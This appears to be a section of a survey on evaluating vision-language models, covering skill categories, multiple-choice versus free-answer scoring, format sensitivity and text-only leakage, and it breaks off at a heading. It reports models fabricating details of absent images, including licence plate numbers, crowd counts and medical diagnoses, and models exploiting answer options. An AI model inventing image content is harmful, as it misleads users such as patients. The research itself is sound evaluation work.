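Newer suites often reuse existing questions and sort them into their own skill categories. *DatBench* assigns 33 datasets to nine skills. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) kept 7,262 questions from 18 benchmarks after an audit and sorted them into seven skills. The table compares their lists with two of the 2023 lists. "OCR" (optical character recognition) here means reading text in an image, and "grounding" means marking the object that a phrase refers to.

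| Area | *MMBench* (20 skills) | *MM-Vet* (6) | *DatBench* (9) | *MMGist* (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | OCR | OCR | Document understanding; scene OCR | Diagram and OCR |
| Charts, tables, diagrams | Structuralized image-text understanding | No separate skill | Chart understanding; diagrams and tables | Diagram and OCR |
| Position and space | Object localization; spatial relationship; physical relation | Spatial awareness | Spatial reasoning; grounding | Spatial understanding |
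| Counting | Part of object localization | Part of recognition | Counting | Part of spatial understanding |
| Mathematics | No separate skill | Math | Math and logic | STEM reasoning |
| Outside knowledge | Spread over several skills | Knowledge | No separate skill | Expert knowledge; medical |
| Writing a longer answer | None | Language generation | None | None |

All four lists include reading text and judging position, but otherwise the divisions depend a good deal on who drew them up. Language generation appears only in *MM-Vet*, because a suite whose answers are letters or short phrases can't test it. Only *MMBench* has separate scores for the mood of a picture and for the relationship between the people in it.

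Counting is the skill classified least consistently. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues define it as part of object localization and list a sample question about apples and bananas under that skill. They list another sample, which asks how many tennis balls are on a racket, under physical relation. Two counting questions in the same suite can therefore affect different scores.

Suites also assign the same dataset to different skills. *DatBench* puts CountBench, a set of counting questions, under counting, while *MMGist* puts it under spatial understanding. RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, is under spatial reasoning in *DatBench* and visual perception in *MMGist*. *DatBench* puts the exam questions of MMMU-Pro under "general", and Yuan and colleagues put them under expert knowledge. With the same answers, a model that counts badly but judges positions well would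 have a low spatial score in *MMGist* and a high one in *DatBench*.

Category names can also mislead. Of the 308 logical reasoning questions in *MMBench*, 183 are about charts, tables, code and similar material. When Liu and colleagues report that a model is weak in logical reasoning, it may just be unable to read a bar chart, which Yuan and colleagues would count under diagram and OCR. *DatBench* includes *MMBench* among the datasets in its "general" category, so questions that Liu and colleagues sorted into 20 skills count toward a single score that isn't tied to a specific skill.

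Fu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no generally accepted list of skills and that each benchmark tended to define its own. These lists are still useful, but "spatial" scores from two different suites can't be compared without checking which questions each score is based on. Testing whether the skills on any one list are statistically distinct requires comparing many models' scores.

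### What developers can learn from a profile

Developers want these profiles mainly to decide what to work on next. Yu and colleagues compared LLaVA-13B, a single trained model, with MM-ReAct, a system in which GPT-4 calls other programs to read text, describe objects and do calculations. MM-ReAct scored higher overall, 44.6 to 32.9, and the separate scores show which skills accounted for the lead.

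| Skill | LLaVA-13B | MM-ReAct with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 39.2 | 33.1 |
| Reading text | 22.7 | 65.7 |
| Spatial awareness | 29.6 | 56.8 |
| Maths | 7.7 | 69.2 |

The external programs helped MM-ReAct greatly with text and arithmetic, but it was worse at recognising objects. Given separate scores for each skill, the obvious step is to add a text reader and a calculator to a model that already recognises objects well. A developer who had only the total scores might have adopted the whole MM-ReAct design instead.

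Profiles can also show the effect of changing one part of a model. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA with the same image encoder and image training data but different language models. The stronger language model raised the logical reasoning score by 10.3 points but the attribute reasoning score by only 2.9. It was also larger, with 20 billion parameters rather than 13 billion, so its size may explain some of the gain.

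More recently, Yuan and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, the average score rose from 38.9 to 49.1 on science and maths questions, but only from 59.2 to 60.7 on visual perception. Paying for longer reasoning would probably be a waste in an application that depends on noticing small details. Someone who saw only the average over all seven skills, which rose by 3.8 points, would have missed this.

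The lead of closed models over open ones, whose weights can be downloaded, has also shifted toward questions that need knowledge. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that closed models led mainly on tables and diagrams and on questions that need outside knowledge. In the 2026 results of Yuan and colleagues, the larger open models trailed by 3.7 points on diagrams and text but by 16.5 on expert knowledge. The two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that open developers now have more to gain from improving their models' knowledge than their text reading.

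Skill profiles are easy to misread because some skills are tested with harder questions. To show that strong models are uneven, Yuan and colleagues cite Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scores 77.2 on spatial understanding and 31.5 on visual logic, a gap of 45.7 points. But the averages over all 27 models are 60.4 on spatial understanding and 22.5 on visual logic, a gap of 37.9. Most of the model's gap is therefore due to harder questions in visual logic, and the model is above average on both skills.

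GPT-5 scores higher than ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite on expert knowledge (60.9 to 53.8) but lower on spatial understanding (63.6 to 74.8). Both models answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the reversal. The better choice between these two models therefore depends on the job, which supports Yuan and colleagues' view that developers should report scores by skill.

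Even a reliable low score shows only which group of questions a model gets wrong. A model can fail a chart question because it misreads a label, confuses two colours or compares the bars wrongly. Each of these problems needs a different fix, so someone still has to read the wrong answers to find the cause.

### Skills that the lists leave out

A developer who works from a profile of skill scores will tend to neglect whatever it leaves out. The gaps Fu and colleagues listed include instruction following, complex reasoning, multi-turn conversation, creativity, and commercial tasks such as reading invoices and operating software through its screens.

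New versions of the early suites soon covered more skills. *SEED-Bench-2* (2023) came out four months after the original, with 24,371 questions and 27 skills instead of 12, and it tests whether models can generate images as well as text. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) added a seventh skill, understanding a sequence of images and text, because each question in the first version had only one image. Adding a skill means either running more questions or having fewer for each skill.

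Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?* that most benchmarks test skills in isolation and so reveal little about whether a model can combine information from text, images, sound and video. Adding more tests of separate skills doesn't answer this objection. They give the example of a model that describes the sound of a glass breaking although the glass in the video stays intact. Such a model might score well on separate tests of sound and video, so its profile would not show the fault.

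They name several other neglected abilities, including tracking events and positions over time, even when objects pass out of view, and predicting physical outcomes, such as what happens to a glass that falls on a hard floor. They also want tests of selective attention, in which a model must pick out the relevant signal and ignore distractions. They rate still-image benchmarks low on coverage of time, physical behaviour and the combination of modalities, and medium on spatial reasoning and attention. Driving and robotics tests get mostly high ratings. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results.

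The objection applies more to some suites than to others. Yu and colleagues designed *MM-Vet* to test skills in combination, and any question about a picture requires a model to relate words to an image. But they acknowledge that their suite covers only images and text. A suite that claims only to test answering questions about pictures could reasonably be defended for leaving out sound. That defense is less convincing for a suite presented as a comprehensive evaluation, as *MME* is in its title.

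Adding a skill to a test suite doesn't guarantee that the questions test it. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,143 questions from existing benchmarks that give a model several images and are meant to require combining them. Its first audit removed 6,434 questions (20%) because one image was enough to answer them, and another 1,007 because the text alone was enough.

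## Multiple-choice and free answers compared

Multiple choice avoids the errors of exact matching, but it shows the model the right answer among the options. Researchers can estimate how much this helps the model by asking the same question about the same image without the options. Joshi, Yin and colleagues did this when they built *DatBench* (*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, 2026).

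### Removing the options

The researchers tested 27 open models with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters. The most detailed results are for AI2D, a set of about 3,000 questions on school science diagrams. In the multiple-choice version, each model picked one of the options. In the free-answer version, the researchers removed the options and each model wrote its own answer. They then used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to check whether that answer meant the same as the option AI2D lists as correct.

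Average accuracy fell from 77.56% on multiple choice to 40.53% on free answers, a loss of 37 points. The abstract gives the drop as "up to 35%", which doesn't fit that average. Joshi and colleagues report that the two scores are closer together for models above 80% on multiple choice, while weaker models drop more sharply. But the model with the best multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 points, almost as much as the average, so the two scores were far apart even for that model.

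Some questions make no sense without their options. In LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles, the options are pictures, and the model has to choose the one that comes next in a sequence. For many questions in MMBench and in MME-RealWorld, a set of detailed real-world scenes, only the options make clear what kind of answer is expected. Others concern crowds of objects and test whether the model can tell tens from hundreds, because an exact count would be unreasonable to expect. The researchers left all of these as multiple choice.

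*DatBench* applies CircularEval to questions that need their options. Models that scored 20–30% on single attempts scored close to zero under its stricter rule.

### Guessing, hints and grading

The 37-point fall on AI2D could come from lost guesses, lost hints or stricter grading. The share due to guessing can be estimated. Suppose a model gets a share k of the questions right without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its score s is then

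$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 77.56% gives k = 70.1%, so lucky guesses contributed about 7.5 points. A second estimate starts from the free answers. If the models knew only the 40.53% of questions they answered correctly without options and guessed the rest, they would score 55.4% with options, including 14.9 points from guessing. On either estimate, guessing explains less than half of the fall, and the other two causes account for the remaining 22 to 30 points.

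Guessing distorts results more when researchers count an item as solved if any one of several models gets it right. By the *DatBench* formula, the chance that at least one random guesser gets a four-option item right is 76% with five guessers and 99.96% with 27, the number of models in the study. CircularEval lowers these chances to about 2% and 10%. The average accuracy on AI2D doesn't have this problem, because random guessers average 25% however many there are.

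Options also work as hints. They indicate what kind of answer is expected and how specific it should be. A model can also check its answer against the list, which it can't do when answering freely. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues report that language models usually tried to solve a problem as if it had no options. If their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

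Part of the fall in scores without answer options probably comes from vague questions rather than a lack of knowledge. For example, if a question asks what the part labelled C shows in a diagram of an insect's life cycle, "a larva", "a caterpillar" and "the second stage" may all be true. Only the options show which one the question writer had in mind.

The third possible cause is that the judge rejected correct answers because of their wording. The AI2D experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of lost hints, but results elsewhere suggest that it is smaller. In VISTAQA, the judge Qwen2.5-14B had a kappa of 0.84 with human graders, or roughly 8% disagreement. If Qwen3-30B made errors at that rate on AI2D, and all of them were wrongful rejections, grading would account for about 8 of the 37 points.

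Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a program can check free answers by rule. Chandak and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, with and without options. It solved about 52% without options and scored much higher with them. In 85% of the cases where the two marks disagreed, the model had chosen the right option but failed to solve the problem without options. Overly strict grading can't explain this pattern, but the problems have no images, so the size of the effect may differ on AI2D.

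### Removing the question

The options can give away the answer even when the model isn't given the image or the question. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the list of options alone. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark *MMMU* with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%.

This shows that the right options differ from the wrong ones in ways that a model can learn. It doesn't show that models without such fine-tuning use those differences, because the model tested had been fine-tuned on other questions of the same kind. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 41% after this kind of fine-tuning and 23% without it.

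Adding more wrong options may make this problem worse. The original text benchmark, MMLU, has four options per question, and the fine-tuned model scored 39% on it, 14 points above chance. MMLU-Pro has ten, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the model scored 31 points above chance. The extra options reduced the chance of guessing correctly at random, but they also made the correct answer easier to pick out.

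Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, tested models on images with the questions removed. Their suite, PoVisLE, has 2,366 handwritten questions about Polish culture and language, in three formats. Models still received the options for multiple-choice items and an instruction to answer yes or no for yes/no items, but only the image for free-answer items. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the strongest models.

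| Model | Multiple choice, full input | Multiple choice, no question | Yes/no, no question | Free answer, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 65.9 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking) | 64.1 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 45.4 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50.0 | 0 |

Qwen3.5-397B kept 85% of its multiple-choice score without seeing the question. This is remarkable because PoVisLE uses CircularEval, which puts chance at 0.4%. The researchers had also already reviewed items that models solved more than about 60% of the time without the question. While writing the suite, they replaced the wrong options in these items or turned them into free-answer questions.

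The models needed the picture for much of this, so the result doesn't show that they ignored it. Given a photograph of a famous castle and a list of castle names, a model can easily infer the question, but it still has to recognise the castle to pick the right name. Such an item tests recognition but not whether the model understood the question, which matters in a suite that is partly about language.

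Nobody could give the expected answer to an unknown question about a picture except by luck, so the zeros for free answers show only that this format has no options to leak information.

### Labels and punctuation

Scores can depend on how the options are formatted, even when the options themselves stay the same. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, gave seven models the questions of five benchmarks in 48 formats. They combined four kinds of label (A, a, 1 and I), four ways to punctuate the label (a colon, a full stop, one bracket or two) and three separators between options (a line break, a comma or a semicolon). They also rotated the options, so a preference for certain positions can't explain the results.

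The most extreme case was LLaVA-OneVision on A-OKVQA. With capital letters, full stops and commas, it scored 89.9%, the best of the seven models. With labels like "(a)" and line breaks, the benchmark's standard format, it scored 42.4%, second from last.

Most of that collapse happened because the model failed to reply in the required form. Only 47.5% of its replies in the bad format were valid labels, and about 89% of those were correct, about the same share as in the good format. Only the bare label was accepted, so "a)" would have counted as wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that invalid replies had little effect on their results overall, which is fair for most formats but not for their headline example.

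The results with Roman numerals are better evidence that a label can interfere with choosing an answer. In prompts with full stops and line breaks, LLaVA-OneVision scored 91.1% with capital letters as labels and 59.9% with Roman numerals, although more than 99% of its replies were valid labels in both cases.

One cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, or tokens, before the model processes it. The tokenizer may cut "(a)" into "(a" and ")", so the model never receives "a" as a separate token, although it has to output "a" as its answer. Formats that were split this way lowered LLaVA-OneVision's scores by an average of 31 points and Qwen2-VL's by 18, but didn't lower Phi-4's or Qwen2.5-VL's. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and Gemma-3's scores varied least.

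*MMMU* and MMMU-Pro both label their options in the "(A)" style. On A-OKVQA with line breaks, changing the labels from "A." to "(A)" lowered Qwen2-VL's score from 86.6% to 79.0% but barely changed LLaVA-OneVision's, so LLaVA-OneVision's lead grew from 4.5 to 11.8 points.

These large swings came from small models released between 2023 and 2025. The researchers also tested some larger and newer models on V*Bench, which asks about small details in large images.

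| Model | Lowest score over 48 formats | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6 | 71.8 |

A range of three to six points won't hide a big difference in ability. GPT-5.2-mini beat GPT-5.2-nano in every format, and the larger Gemma always beat the smaller. But it can reverse a close ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32B version in seven formats. Choosing each model's best format on one benchmark and using it on the others prevented the worst drops in score but didn't reliably raise scores. Rosenthal and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers at least report the format they use.

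### The case for matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options but keeping the reference answer. The model answers freely, and a second model decides only whether the answer means the same as the reference. They compared this method with several others on the MATH problems, using the rule-based checker as the standard. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

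| Method | Agreement with the checker (π) |
|---|---|
| Model assigns a probability to each option, and the most probable counts as its answer | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to the reference | 0.98 |

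DeepSeek-V3 without the reference was a much worse grader than Qwen3-1.7B with it, despite being hundreds of times larger. A grader with the reference doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The method with the lowest figure is close to the one in *SEED-Bench*, which also scores the probability of each option. It may do badly partly because the model cannot work through a problem before answering, which would matter less for a question about the colour of a car.

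The researchers graded 800 ordinary-language answers from four models by hand, spending more than a minute on each. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. When recent models compared the answers with reference answers, their grades agreed with the human grades much more closely than multiple-choice marks did.

With free answers, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points and the best model reached only 60%, so a test that had looked nearly solved still had room for improvement. Several GPT models rose in the rankings, while open models such as Llama-4 Scout fell. Evaluating free answers cost no more overall, since models write longer replies when they have options to consider.

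*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* supports the criticism of multiple choice with a larger comparison of 27 language models on 15 benchmarks. The models built for long reasoning gained the most from seeing the options first, and harder wrong options didn't reliably remove the advantage. If vision-language models behave the same way, improvement alone won't close the gap between formats. The study also found that the wrong option a model picks often doesn't reflect the mistake it made, which is a problem for developers who use wrong answers to diagnose a weak skill.

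Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue for refining multiple choice with methods from educational testing instead of abandoning it. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a vague reply or a list of several answers, and they suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the matching score as a check. A model that did well only under matching would then be suspect.

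### How far the argument extends to images

All of these experiments used text, except the options-only test on MMMU-Pro. The findings about grading seem to carry over well to visual questions when answers are short, since GPT-5.4 agreed closely with people in VISTAQA.

The format also appears to change how vision-language models rank. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked seven models on three benchmarks, with and without the answer options, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on only half. It was 0.67 on V*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K (a set of high-resolution images) and 0.09 on A-OKVQA, where the rankings agreed on little more than half the pairs. Seven models is a small sample, and the researchers didn't systematically check their judge model, which came from the same family as some of the models it graded.

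Their finding shows that the formats give different results, but not which format is right. The argument for free answers depends on each question having a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their text questions because the wording was too vague without the options or because several answers were correct. Most of the remaining questions were about science and mathematics.

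Questions about everyday photographs may lose even more. Mañas and colleagues found that exact matching most often rejected correct answers because the question had several good ones. A model judge has the same problem when it is given only one reference answer. Matching should work best for questions about reading text, counting and charts, which usually have one answer. It is much less suitable for questions about what people in a scene are doing or feeling, unless the benchmark stores several references.

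Kołos and colleagues decided against using a model to judge free answers because it might share the cultural blind spots they wanted to test. Instead, they compare each answer with a list of accepted forms and require correct Polish spelling, so a model that capitalizes the name of the Warsaw Uprising, against Polish convention, gets no credit. They acknowledge that a correct description can differ from the usual Polish term.

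### Changing the question

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept the answers free-form and changed the questions. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks, each with its original question, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. Eleven models answered all five questions, and Qwen3-14B graded the answers. The table shows averages over the eleven models.

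| Question | What Gemini worked from | Average accuracy | Answers that human reviewers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 56.9% | – |
| Multi-Signal | Image, original question and simpler questions from a chat | 44.8% | 11.9% |
| Subquestion-Guided | Image and simpler questions written in one pass | 40.6% | 11.7% |
| Question-Guided | Image and original question | 33.0% | 21.9% |
| Vision-Grounded | Image only | 25.0% | 42.8% |

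Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Because the pictures stay the same, Singla and colleagues take the falling scores as a first sign that models rely on the wording of familiar questions. They acknowledge that the new questions might just be harder.

That seems to be most of the explanation. Gemini was told to write difficult questions, not to reword the old ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing the way the 48 formats isolate the effect of punctuation. The answers in the two hardest sets also needed the most correction, which suggests that their questions were harder to answer unambiguously.

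The paper's control test supports the same conclusion. Six of the smaller models also answered the original questions without the images and got only 5–9% right. The wording alone could therefore have added at most about 9 points to their scores, but their average was 32 points lower on the Vision-Grounded questions than on the original ones.

Five small open models fell furthest, to 10–16% on the hardest questions, but Qwen3.5-9B, which is also small and open, scored 42.0% on those questions, the highest of all eleven models. The results therefore also don't fit the paper's summary, which attributes the fall to 10–16% to open models in general.

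## Experiments that take the image away

Researchers can test more directly whether a model needs the picture by asking the same questions with and without it and comparing the accuracies. Singla and colleagues ran this test as a control, and their six smaller models got only 5–9% of the original free-answer questions right from the text alone. On multiple-choice benchmarks, text-only accuracy is often several times higher.

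A model can score well without the image for several reasons. The answer may be common knowledge, such as the colour of a banana. The question or the options may reveal it, or one answer may be so common in the benchmark that it is likely to be right. The test items, or near copies of them, may also have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. These are all forms of answer leakage, meaning ways to get the answer without using the image. Lucky guesses also raise the score, but they aren't leakage.

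### Language priors and balanced pairs

In the 2015 VQA dataset, the first few words of a question were often enough for a good guess. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was 87% accurate. One cause was that the annotators could see the picture as they wrote, so they asked about things that were in it, such as a clock tower.

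Goyal and colleagues balanced the dataset question by question, because if they had only evened out the answers over the whole dataset, a model could still have learned that "Is there a clock" nearly always goes with "yes" and "Is the man standing" usually goes with "no". For each question, a program found the 24 pictures most similar to the original. A crowdworker chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. A text-only model has to give the same answer for both pictures, so it can't get both fully right. The resulting dataset, VQAv2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

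The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24, often because the alternative is rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9%, the most common answer to the new picture was the same as for the original. The table compares a text-only model with the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge.

| Training data | Test data | Text-only model | Challenge winner, with images |
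|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

When the training and test data were both balanced, the model with images led by 16 points, up from 12. But the text-only model still reached 73% of the winner's score.

### Gain and leakage in MMStar

Vision-language models built on large language models can draw on a great deal of knowledge, which worsens the old problem of models answering without using the image. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), eight language models answered questions from six benchmarks without the images. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 46.2% of those in AI2D, at least six of the eight models answered correctly. Some questions needed only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?"),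 and others contained their own answer ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?").

The researchers used the same eight models to build a cleaner benchmark, MMStar. They started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that at most two models had answered correctly. Three experts then selected 1,500 that they judged to need the picture, 250 for each of six skills. The best language model scored 26.4% on the finished set, against a chance level of 24.6%.

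They also proposed two measures for comparing models. Let $S_v$ be a model's score with images, $S_{wv}$ its score without them, and $S_t$ the score of the language model it was built from, before any training on images. Then

$$\text{multi-modal gain} = S_v - S_{wv}$$

$$\text{multi-modal leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

The second measure is based on the idea that training on images shouldn't help a model answer questions whose images are missing. If it does, the training data may have contained the test items.

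| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Base language model | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V on MMMU | 53.6 | 45.1 | 41.2 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini Pro Vision on MMMU | 44.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE on MMMU | 44.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4V on MMBench | 69.6 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 52.0 | 5.4 |

Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model, did almost as well on MMMU without the images as with them. Its leakage of 17.9 is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because the figure depends heavily on how readily the base model, Mixtral-8x7B, answers. Mixtral scored 25.7 when given only the question and options, and 35.1 when the prompt also included two worked examples, which the researchers found reduced refusals and made the answer format more consistent. Using the higher score would cut the leakage to 8.5.

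The highest leakage on MMStar itself, Monkey-Chat's 17.6, is more clearly an artefact. Monkey-Chat scored 24.8 without images, which is chance level. Its base model, Qwen-7B, scored 7.2, far below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on images evidently taught Monkey-Chat to pick an option when asked, and the formula counts the resulting gain as leakage.

Refusals also distort the gain from adding images. On MMStar, GPT-4V scored 57.1 with images and InternLM-XComposer2 scored 55.4, but their gains were 43.6 and 28.1. GPT-4V scored only 13.5 without images, presumably because it often declined to answer, which is sensible when there is no picture. The 15.5-point difference in gains therefore doesn't show that GPT-4V got that much more out of the images.

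### Answers about pictures that don't exist

Many newer models answer questions about an image even when they aren't given one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, March 2026) wrote 200 open-ended questions that each refer to a picture, and sent them to models with no picture attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted every reply that did neither as a "mirage", their term for describing an image that nobody provided.

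All the models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. With no image to look at, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide. GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with supporting detail. When the researchers added a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

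The chat versions of these models detected the missing image more often than the versions that programmers use, but the difference largely disappeared when the message mentioned an attachment. In another test, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Taken together, replies that named a disease were more common than replies of "normal" or no diagnosis. The prompt was misleading, but a model could be in much the same position after a failed upload.

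*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports similar rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten subject areas. Those tests included unrelated and blank images, so a model may answer even when the picture plainly doesn't fit the question.

### How much of the score survives

The second part of the Mirage study measured how well these image-free answers score on benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME are general or academic, and the last two use video. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM medicine in general. The researchers used the same prompts with and without the images and did not tell the models when an image was missing. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, which discouraged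 it from declining.

The researchers divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. Without images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy across the six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

MMMU-Pro's designers had removed questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got 47.9% right without the images in the four-option version used here. Newer language models can evidently answer some questions that the models used for filtering could not.

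The ratio exaggerates the problem, however, because it counts lucky guesses in both scores. Suppose a model scores 56% without the image and 80% with it on a four-option test. The ratio is 56/80, or 70%. A model that knew nothing would still score 25%, so a fairer comparison subtracts the chance level c from the text-only accuracy T and from the accuracy with images V:

$$\frac{T - c}{V - c} = \frac{56 - 25}{80 - 25} \approx 56\%$$

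The inflation is worst on yes/no questions such as those in VQA-RAD. A model that scores 75% with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, although it has learned nothing from the text. This may partly explain why medical benchmarks have such high mirage scores. Asadi and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of writing expert-level questions that need the image, and to how much a model can infer from how common each disease is.

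The reported figures are enough to calculate both versions for three models and three benchmarks. The table assumes five options per question for MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

| Benchmark and chance level | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
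| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Over these nine pairs, the average falls from 63% to 47% after the correction, which is still high for tests of vision. Asadi and colleagues also write that, in every pair they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, where the images added 40 and 37 points. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the three models with images and the worst without them on all three benchmarks, so its lead can't come from better guessing.

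### An answerable question may still get a visual answer

Even the corrected ratio doesn't measure how often a model answers without using the picture. A person who knows that bananas are usually yellow can still look at the one in the photograph. In the example with 56% and 80%, the model got at least 24 of every 100 questions right only with the image. For the other 56 correct answers, it may have relied on the text every time, on the picture every time, or on some mixture. Text-only accuracy shows that a benchmark doesn't require a model to use the image, which is a fault in the benchmark even if the model does use it. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit, saying they don't claim that models never use images.

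*Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to classify individual answers by comparing a model's replies with and without the image. If the two are nearly the same, the answer counts as mirage-like. The paper acknowledges that this is a proxy, since the output alone can't show whether the model used the image. The proxy will mislabel some answers that do rely on the image. For example, a model that looks at a picture of a yellow banana to identify its color will answer "yellow", just as it would without the picture.

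Changing the image gives stronger evidence than removing it. If a model says "yellow" for a yellow banana and "green" for an unripe one, it must be using the image. VQAv2's pairs work this way. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) includes tests with blank images, wrong images from the same field and images from unrelated fields. It compares its design with that of *Mirage Probes*, which has no wrong-image test.

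### Telling the model to guess

Researchers who check a benchmark for answer leakage often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues added two sentences doing this to GPT-5.1's prompt, its accuracy fell on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The model did better without the warning in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

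The researchers suggest that when the model behaves as if there were an image, it can draw on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told the image is missing. That is possible, but the added sentences also asked for a written reason, so they changed more than what the model was told about the image. The researchers call their account of the mechanism inferential. Even if it is wrong, a check that tells the model the image is missing can underestimate how much the model gets from the text.

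In a related test without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests familiarity with those datasets. The name contains no information about any one question, but it could help a model recall the usual style of answers or the items themselves. The prompts in the main experiment all named the benchmark, so its text-only scores probably include some of this benefit.

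### The chest X-ray model that never had an X-ray

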